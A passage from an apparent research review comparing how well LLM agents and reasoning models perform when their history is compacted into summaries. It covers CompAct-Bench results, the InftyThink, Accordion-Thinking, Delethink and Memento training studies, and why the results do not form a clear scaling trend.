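Comparisons within CompAct-Bench avoid this problem because both sides have the same limit. Chen and colleagues also had the agent continue without a summary, to see how much it could learn from the files alone. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Results with a summary are averaged over the twelve summarisers.

| What the agent has besides the task | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
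|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: original files, no summary | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Coding: files as they were at the cut, no summary | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding: files as they were at the cut, and a summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Search: no summary | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Search: a summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |

After a cut at 75%, the changed files raise the coding score by 56 points and the summary adds another 14. A search agent has no files to go back to, so the summary is its only record. The summary adds 26 to 27 points wherever the cut falls, but later cuts still hurt searches more because the agent has more findings to lose and fewer actions left to find them again.

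Another reason the coding score is high after late cuts is that the agent has often nearly finished by then. Of the successful continuations, 41% took no more than two further actions. Each task had only one cut, so the columns cover different tasks, with 26 to 33 in each.

The agent benefits from files only once it has written its progress into them. When working on one bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, it had found the cause and a function that would help fix it, but had not yet changed any code. Four of the twelve summaries omitted the function. The agent failed every time it continued from one of those, and spent about four of its eight remaining actions finding the function again. Four of the eight summaries that named the function led to a working fix.

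### Omitted facts and changed status

To find out what goes wrong, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol list the information an agent would need at each cut and check the summaries for it. The summaries kept 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%.

Among failed continuations, agents repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had omitted an important fact. Summaries that presented an open guess as settled were more common when the agent stopped early with a wrong answer (56.7% of those failures) than when it ran out of actions (46.0%). These associations cover only failures, so they don't show how often summaries with the same errors led to success.

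In one printed example, an agent had to find the name of a yacht that a bird had attacked. The right name, *Seeker 1*, had appeared in the search results among fake pages that gave another name. Nine of the twelve summaries omitted it, and three dismissed it or listed it among the spam. None of the continuations searched for it, and all ran out of actions.

In another search, the agent was looking for a school with a Latin name and had just found Emmanuel College, which matched some of the clues but has a Hebrew name. One summary listed the college under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted the wrong answer two actions later.

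A third search shows that how a summary treats a fact can matter even when every summary includes it. The agent needed an article with seven authors. It had found one that matched a rare clue but had eight authors, and had moved on. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors. Three treated the article as ruled out and one just noted the mismatch, and the agent found the right answer from all four. The other eight left open whether the article was the right one. From three of those, the agent found the right answer after 22 to 36 actions. From the other five, it used up all 39 actions while investigating the article or its authors again.

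Scaffolds' instructions for summaries may encourage such distortions. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents and found that most include instructions to report decisions and next steps. A summariser that has to report decisions may record a guess as a decision.

Summarising can also help. In one search, the agent had gone through about 700,000 characters of results without settling on an answer. When GPT-5.6-Sol reread the results to summarise them, it found two relevant ones that the agent had never opened. The agent then finished in 3 actions, compared with 49 in the original run. This resembles the gains from short contexts on the multiplication lists, but here the summariser also did part of the search.

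### Why the losses differ so much

An agent that needs four commands to find a forgotten function again uses half of an eight-action allowance, but the same four commands hardly matter in a run of several hours. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Salle and colleagues' agents had six to ten hours per task and could earn partial credit, whereas CompAct-Bench counts a task as failed if the agent needs even one action more than its allowance. All of Salle and colleagues' tasks also let the agent keep its work in files, while the worst losses in CompAct-Bench came from searches and office tasks.

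The histories also differ in length. The coding histories in CompAct-Bench averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens when they were compacted, which is earlier than any ordinary scaffold would do it, so the summaries had to fit into a few hundred tokens. Reducing a 160,000-token history to 10% would leave 16,000 tokens, enough for a detailed account of the work, although the summary would also have more to cover.

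CompAct-Bench keeps the original instructions word for word, so it cannot detect the loss of task rules that Salle and colleagues found. Together, the two studies suggest that summaries regularly omit useful information, and that scores fall mainly when the agent cannot find that information again in the time it has.

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison with full history that both studies lack. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with their whole history in view and with frequent compaction, which kept the context short (usually about 16,000 to 50,000 tokens). With compaction, the models lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of tasks, including software bugs, command-line work and questions that require several Wikipedia articles. On software tasks, performance did not collapse even when the agent took at most one action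 before each compaction.

GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote summaries in CompAct-Bench, but for another model, which solved only 59.5% of the tasks with them. Despite this difference in role, the contrast suggests that the strict limits account for much of that loss. Belcak and colleagues' tasks also suit compaction in the way Salle and colleagues describe, because the code stays on disk and the agent can reopen a Wikipedia article that is no longer in its context.

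Compaction does much worse when an answer depends on nearly every line of the material. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where a few documents contain the answer, and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where almost every line matters.

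## Whether training and larger models close the gap

A model that has never had to continue from its own summaries may leave out facts it will need or fail to use the facts it kept. Training could correct both faults, and a larger model might make fewer of these mistakes even without it. The best evidence on training comes from three projects in which models learned to summarise their mathematical reasoning and continue from the summaries.

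### Learning to summarise by imitation

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *InftyThink*, used imitation alone. Their model reasons for up to about 4,000 tokens and writes a summary, then starts a new round in which it sees only the question and that summary. It stops when it writes an answer instead of a summary, or after ten rounds. They made the training examples from 220,000 mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-R1:

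1. A program cuts each solution at sentence or paragraph boundaries into segments of less than 4,000 tokens.
2. Llama-3.3-70B writes a summary of the progress after each segment, with all the earlier segments in view.
3. Each segment becomes a separate example. The model reads the question and the previous summary, and learns to write the segment and the next summary (or the answer).

For the full-context baseline, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on the uncut solutions. These are the gaps in percentage points:

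| Starting model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | −4.3 | −10 | −9.4 | −5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −1.8 | −11 | −9.0 | −4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.2 | −13 | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.8 | −3 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.5 | −7 | −4.7 | −1.2 |

The last column counts every problem equally, so it mostly reflects MATH-500, a set of 500 fairly easy contest problems. The AIME gaps for the bottom three models are approximate values calculated from the other columns.

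Almost every gap is negative, but the baseline may have been weak. Many base models first train on texts of only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and 46% of the uncut solutions are longer than 4,000, so the baseline had to learn to write much longer texts than those it had first trained on. Yan and colleagues tried the standard fix of rescaling the model's position numbers to fit longer texts. It helped a little, but less than the summaries did. The summarising models also wrote somewhat more than the baseline. The 7B model, for example, wrote 6,750 tokens per problem with summaries and 5,990 without.

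Another of their experiments is better evidence of what happens in practice. They fine-tuned R1-Distill 1.5B on the uncut solutions, then had it continue from summaries, which it had not been trained to do.

| R1-Distill 1.5B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 85.5 | 24.8 | 34.7 |
| Own summaries, no practice | 83.6 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Summaries by Llama-3.3-70B, no practice | 84.1 | 26.7 | 31.9 |
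| Own summaries, after InftyThink training | 88.1 | 29.4 | 35.5 |

Without training, the model lost 7.9 points on GPQA Diamond. A much larger summariser recovered about five of those points, so most of the loss came from poor summaries. The trained model scored higher than the full-context setup on all three tests, although its lead on GPQA Diamond was under a point.

### Adding reinforcement learning

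Imitation teaches a model the format of a summary but never tests whether its own summaries are good enough to continue from. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, therefore added reinforcement learning. After an imitation stage, their model attempts problems in up to five rounds and decides for itself when to summarise. As in Delethink, every token in every round gets the same credit, which depends on the final answer. The full-context baseline also had imitation training followed by reinforcement learning. This table gives average accuracy over MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and two AIME contests, with gaps calculated from unrounded scores:

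| Model and stage | Full context | Summaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, imitation only | 41.7 | 44.1 | −2.4 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 47.3 | 54.0 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation only | 53.8 | 53.7 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, reinforcement learning | 57.1 | 58.7 | −1.6 |

Reinforcement learning helped both arrangements, but helped the summarising models more. The change was smaller in the 4B model than in the 1.5B model, but this may have little to do with size, since the 4B model trained for 500 steps and the 1.5B model for 1,000.

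Part of the lead comes from writing more. After reinforcement learning, the summarising 1.5B model used 20,000 tokens per problem on average and its full-context counterpart 14,500. Yan and colleagues also trained versions with a reward for finishing in fewer rounds:

R = 1 − ((n − 1)/5)² for a right answer in n rounds, and 0 for a wrong one

A right answer earns 1 if it takes one round, 0.84 if it takes three and 0.36 if it takes five. With this reward, the 1.5B model used only 10,700 tokens and still scored 3.3 points above full context, about half its previous lead. The 4B model used 10,300 tokens, compared with 13,600 for full context, and scored half a point below full context. So the 1.5B model's advantage doesn't depend entirely on generating extra tokens, though the 4B model's may.

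To find out what the 1.5B model had learned, Yan and colleagues replaced its summaries with ones written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The swap raised the AIME 2024 score by 2.9 points before reinforcement learning but lowered it by 2.5 points afterwards. The small model had learned to write summaries that worked better for it than the larger model's, either because they contained more of the information it needed or because it had adapted to its own style.

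But better summaries explain only a small part of the improvement. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 29.5% to 50.9% during reinforcement learning, and it still scored 48.4% when given the other model's summaries. Choosing when to summarise seems to matter about as much as the wording, since forcing a summary after every 5,000 tokens lowered the trained model's score by another 2.5 points. Most of the improvement must come from better reasoning within each round, or from better use of the summaries the model receives.

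### The same weights with and without the earlier steps

InftyThink's baseline never writes summaries, so its gap mixes the effect of writing them with the effect of deleting the reasoning. *Accordion-Thinking* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects. Its model ends each reasoning step with a summary and can run in two modes. In Unfold mode, all the steps stay in view. In Fold mode, the system deletes each step once its summary is complete, and the model continues from the question and all the summaries so far.

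They first had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 10,000 solutions in this format. They kept the 3,900 that had two to six steps, none too long, and summaries of at least 100 tokens. After imitation training on these and on ordinary solutions, they applied reinforcement learning with the steps always visible, always deleted, or both. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B-Base:

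| Training | 7B, visible | 7B, deleted | Gap | 4B, visible | 4B, deleted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.5 | 45.7 | +2.8 | 47.5 | 42.6 | +4.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, steps visible | 52.2 | 50.3 | +1.9 | 52.0 | 49.2 | +2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, both modes | 52.8 | 52.8 | 0.0 | 52.4 | 52.1 | +0.3 |

Each row compares the same weights run with and without deletion. Reinforcement learning removed a third or more of the gap even when everything stayed visible during training. Training in both modes removed nearly all the rest. The models trained only with deletion scored 52.7% and 52.1%, about the same as the models trained and run with everything visible.

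Yang and colleagues also plot the rewards during training in both modes. With deletion, the reward started about 42 points lower for the 4B model and 27 points lower for the 7B model, but both gaps then disappeared. The early gaps were much larger than the 4.9 and 2.8 points the same models lost on the tests. A solution earns a reward only if it is correct and passes a format check, so formatting failures may have caused much of the early gap.

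The team also trained the same two models with Delethink, which keeps a copy of the end of the earlier reasoning instead of a summary. Before reinforcement learning, the 7B model scored 3.2 points lower with Delethink than with full context, and the 4B model scored 5.9 points lower. Afterwards, both were within half a point of the full-context models. On mathematics of this difficulty, training a model to work with partial context seems to matter more than whether it keeps summaries or copied text.

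The result covers only fairly short solutions, with a handful of deletions per problem. With full context, the longest text the 4B model had to handle on an AIME problem averaged about 12,500 tokens, and no solution could have more than six steps. Even after training, the 4B model's AIME 2024 score fell from 28.4% to 24.6% when Yang and colleagues lowered the limit from 6,000 to 4,000 tokens per step, though this also reduced the total number of tokens it could write.

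### Why a right answer is weak evidence of a good summary

All these reinforcement learning methods reward a summary based on the final answer. Cao and Xie object that the answer also depends on the reasoning after the summary, so the reward does not isolate the summary's contribution.

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 50% of the time after a good first summary and 40% of the time after a poor one, and half of its summaries are good. The average reward is 0.45, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Under the advantage formula that Delethink uses, a right solution gets about +1.1 and a wrong one about −0.9. A good summary leads to each outcome half the time, so its average advantage is about +0.1, while a poor summary's is about −0.1. The useful signal is therefore about a tenth of the size of the random variation.

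Telling these two summaries apart with any confidence would take about 200 continuations from each. Training normally makes only one continuation from each summary, and the model may never write exactly the same summary again. Training also penalises a good first summary when a poor third one ruins the solution.

One remedy, described in *ReSum* (2026), is to compare several continuations from the same point, some with a summary and some without, so that a difference in average reward can be attributed to the summary. In the paper's formal description, the summary is added to the earlier text and doesn't replace it. The comparison therefore measures whether summarising helps, not how much capability is lost by deleting the earlier text.

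Another remedy is to reward the summary before the final answer arrives. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, do this for models that read scientific papers or hold long conversations. A separate model, called a critic, estimates the probability of the information Y that the task will need later, with and without the summary z. The main part of the reward is

log q(Y | z) − log q(Y)

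If the summary raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. Subtracting the second term keeps poor summaries from scoring well just because the question is easy. Jeong and colleagues warn that this reward alone would encourage a summariser to invent text that fits the answer, so they add another for consistency with what the model has just read. They did not test the method on chains of thought.

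Cao and Xie's summariser learns from the solver's next-token predictions and also avoids the final answer. Training it with the 4B solver took 80 steps and five to six hours on three H100 processors. But the solver stays fixed, so it can't learn to reason better or make better use of a summary.

Final-answer rewards still worked in Delethink, InftyThink+ and Accordion-Thinking. Random variation averages out over enough solutions, and Delethink's main run used about a million. Poor credit assignment means training needs more solutions, and it may matter more when solutions contain dozens of summaries and few attempts succeed.

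### Memento at two sizes

Memento hides each block of reasoning after the model has summarised it but keeps the summary's cached entries. Kontonis and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 this way. They report that the average drop in score shrinks from 6.3 points at 8 billion parameters to 3.5 at 32 billion, and conclude that larger models manage compressed context better.

Those figures compare the Memento models with the untouched originals. The controls, which Kontonis and colleagues fine-tuned on the same source solutions without blocks or summaries, give smaller losses:

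| Test | 8B, from original | 8B, from control | 32B, from original | 32B, from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Eleven mathematics contests | 9.2 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| MATH-500 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.6 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Average | 6.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The averages from the control are

8B: (7.4 + 4.1 − 0.4 + 2.0 + 3.5) / 5 = 3.3

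32B: (1.5 + 2.3 + 0.7 + 2.5 + 1.3) / 5 = 1.7

The control removes the harm from fine-tuning a strong model on another model's solutions, here QwQ-32B's. That harm accounts for about half of the original loss at both sizes. The rest comes from both hiding the blocks and learning to write in blocks and summaries. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, models trained on the block format did slightly worse than models trained on ordinary solutions, even when all the blocks stayed visible. So the 3.3 and 1.7 points probably still overstate the loss from hiding text.

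The decline from 3.3 to 1.7 points is also uncertain. If the published errors of the scores are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and each model comes from a single training run. AIME 2026 also appears to count twice, once by itself and once among the eleven contests. Without its separate row, the averages are 2.3 and 1.7 points, a decline of only 0.6. The larger model clearly loses less on contest mathematics, but the evidence for a general effect of size is weak.

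### Coverage, voting and further training

Kontonis and colleagues also ran three of their Memento models 64 times on each problem from three years of the AIME. The table gives the number of problems, out of 90, that each model solved at least once:

| Model | Original | Memento |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82 | 80 |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 84 | 82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83 | 80 |

In total, the Memento models solved seven fewer problems out of 270 than the original models, and the loss does not shrink with size. On average, both versions solved 96.4% of the problems that either one solved. This fits the team's view that Memento models are less consistent but no less able, at least on a contest where the original models already solve over 90% of the problems at least once.

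If right answers are just less frequent, a majority vote over several attempts should recover them. On AIME 2026, two or three attempts were enough for each Memento model to match a single attempt by its original model. This takes two or three times as much computation, and the original models would presumably improve with voting too.

The 32B model already passed its original with two votes, which is odd because a second vote should not help if both attempts give an answer and the system breaks ties at random. The chance of a right result is then p² + p(1 − p) = p, the same as with one attempt. Voting over pairs can help only if some attempts end without an answer and the system ignores them. Unless the result is due to chance, it suggests that part of Memento's loss comes from solutions that run out of tokens. In one published example, the Memento version of Qwen3-8B needed 31,000 tokens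 for a problem that the original solved in 10,000.

Kontonis and colleagues then gave the 8B Memento model 400 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, with the blocks hidden as usual.

| Qwen3-8B | Original | Control | Memento | Memento with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 66.8 | 64.7 | 57.3 | 64.9 |
| Eleven mathematics contests | 54.3 | 49.2 | 45.1 | 49.4 |
| MATH-500 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 90.1 | 91.0 |
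| GPQA Diamond | 61.4 | 57.8 | 55.8 | 62.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.1 | 70.0 | 66.5 | 68.8 |

The average loss relative to the original model fell from 6.3 to 1.8 points, and the model now slightly outscored the control on four of the five tests. But the control had no reinforcement learning. In the InftyThink+ and Accordion-Thinking experiments, reinforcement learning raised the full-context models by 3 to 6 points on average. A control with the same extra training might outscore the model again, so the result doesn't establish that the gap has closed.

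The model also recovered some accuracy because less of its reasoning was hidden. During training it began to write fewer and longer blocks, which kept more text in view, and Kontonis and colleagues had to cap the blocks at 7,000 tokens. A reward for correct answers alone does not encourage short blocks. Peak cache size on the contests rose from 1.08 to 1.48 gigabytes, compared with 2.71 for the original model. On GPQA Diamond, one of the two tests with the largest gains, it rose from 0.56 to 1.24 gigabytes, about the same as the original's 1.23.

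### Large models that have not practised

If size alone helped models cope with deletion, the benefit should also appear without training. Across the four tests that Aghajohari and colleagues ran on untrained models, Delethink's average gap was −3.8 points for R1-Distill 1.5B, −4.4 for the 7B version and −1.3 for the 14B version. All three models gained from deletion, the largest one least, but the largest also had the highest full-context scores, and Delethink had the larger token budget. These averages are therefore weak evidence of how well each size works from a short state.

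They tested two larger open models with equal budgets. With 16K chunks, Qwen3-30B-A3B matched or slightly exceeded its full-context scores, while GPT-OSS-120B scored just below its own. With 8K chunks, both models scored lower than with full context and gained less from longer reasoning.

With 16K chunks, both models solved about as many problems as with full context, and mostly the same ones. On AIME 2024, Qwen3 solved the same problems either way. On AIME 2025, it solved one problem only with full context and another only with Delethink. On GPQA Diamond, each setup solved some questions that the other missed.

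Both models needed larger chunks than R1-Distill 1.5B, so neither supports the idea that more parameters allow a shorter state. Aghajohari and colleagues link Qwen3's need for a long tail partly to its training for a 256,000-token window, compared with 32,000 for the R1-Distill models. A stronger model may write more notes, attempt more complicated solutions and rely on a longer stretch of its own text.

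### Why the results do not form a scaling curve

It is tempting to put all these models in order of size and look for a trend. Memento's average losses from its controls show the problem:

| Model | Parameters | Average loss from control |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 7 billion | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 3.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 1.7 |

Olmo, the smallest model, has the smallest loss. Unlike the other models, it limits attention in 24 of its 32 layers to the latest 4,096 tokens. Most of its layers therefore already worked without much of the earlier text, so Memento took less away. Olmo's control also lost more from fine-tuning than the other controls did, which makes Olmo's loss look smaller when measured against its control. Measured against the original model, its average loss is 5.4 points.

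InftyThink's results have a similar problem, because its small and large models differ in more than size. Its advantage shrinks as models grow, which Yan and colleagues suggest is because summaries partly make up for a small model's limited capacity. But the two smallest models in their series are Qwen2.5-Math models, and the two largest are general Qwen2.5 models. The Math models have a short context window, which Yang and colleagues had to extend to 32,768 tokens for Accordion-Thinking. A short window would handicap the full-context baseline at the small sizes and produce the same pattern even if capacity had no effect. The R1-Distill series has the same split, since DeepSeek built the 1.5B and 7B versions on Qwen2.5-Math and the 14B version on general Qwen2.5. The 32B model also gains more from InftyThink than the 14B model does, so the advantage does not shrink steadily with size.

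Even parameter count is an unclear measure of size. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and GPT-OSS-120B uses about 5 billion. By that count, both are smaller than Qwen3-8B.

A scaling curve would need several sizes from one model family, with the same data, the same amount of training and a full-context version of each. Memento comes closest, with two sizes of Qwen3, but two sizes are too few to show whether a trend continues. Its 32B model had no reinforcement learning, and Memento keeps its cached entries, so the result may not apply to restarts. Accordion-Thinking's 7B model is the largest in these experiments that had both reinforcement learning with restarts and a full-context counterpart with the same kind of training.

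The comparisons of trained models also cover a narrow range of tasks, mostly contest mathematics with some science and programming questions. InftyThink, Accordion-Thinking and Memento did not test crosswords, on which Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 4.5 points without practice, or measure how well models re-check deleted work. The agent experiments include much stronger models, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 come from different developers that do not publish model sizes, so their results can't separate the effects of size and training.
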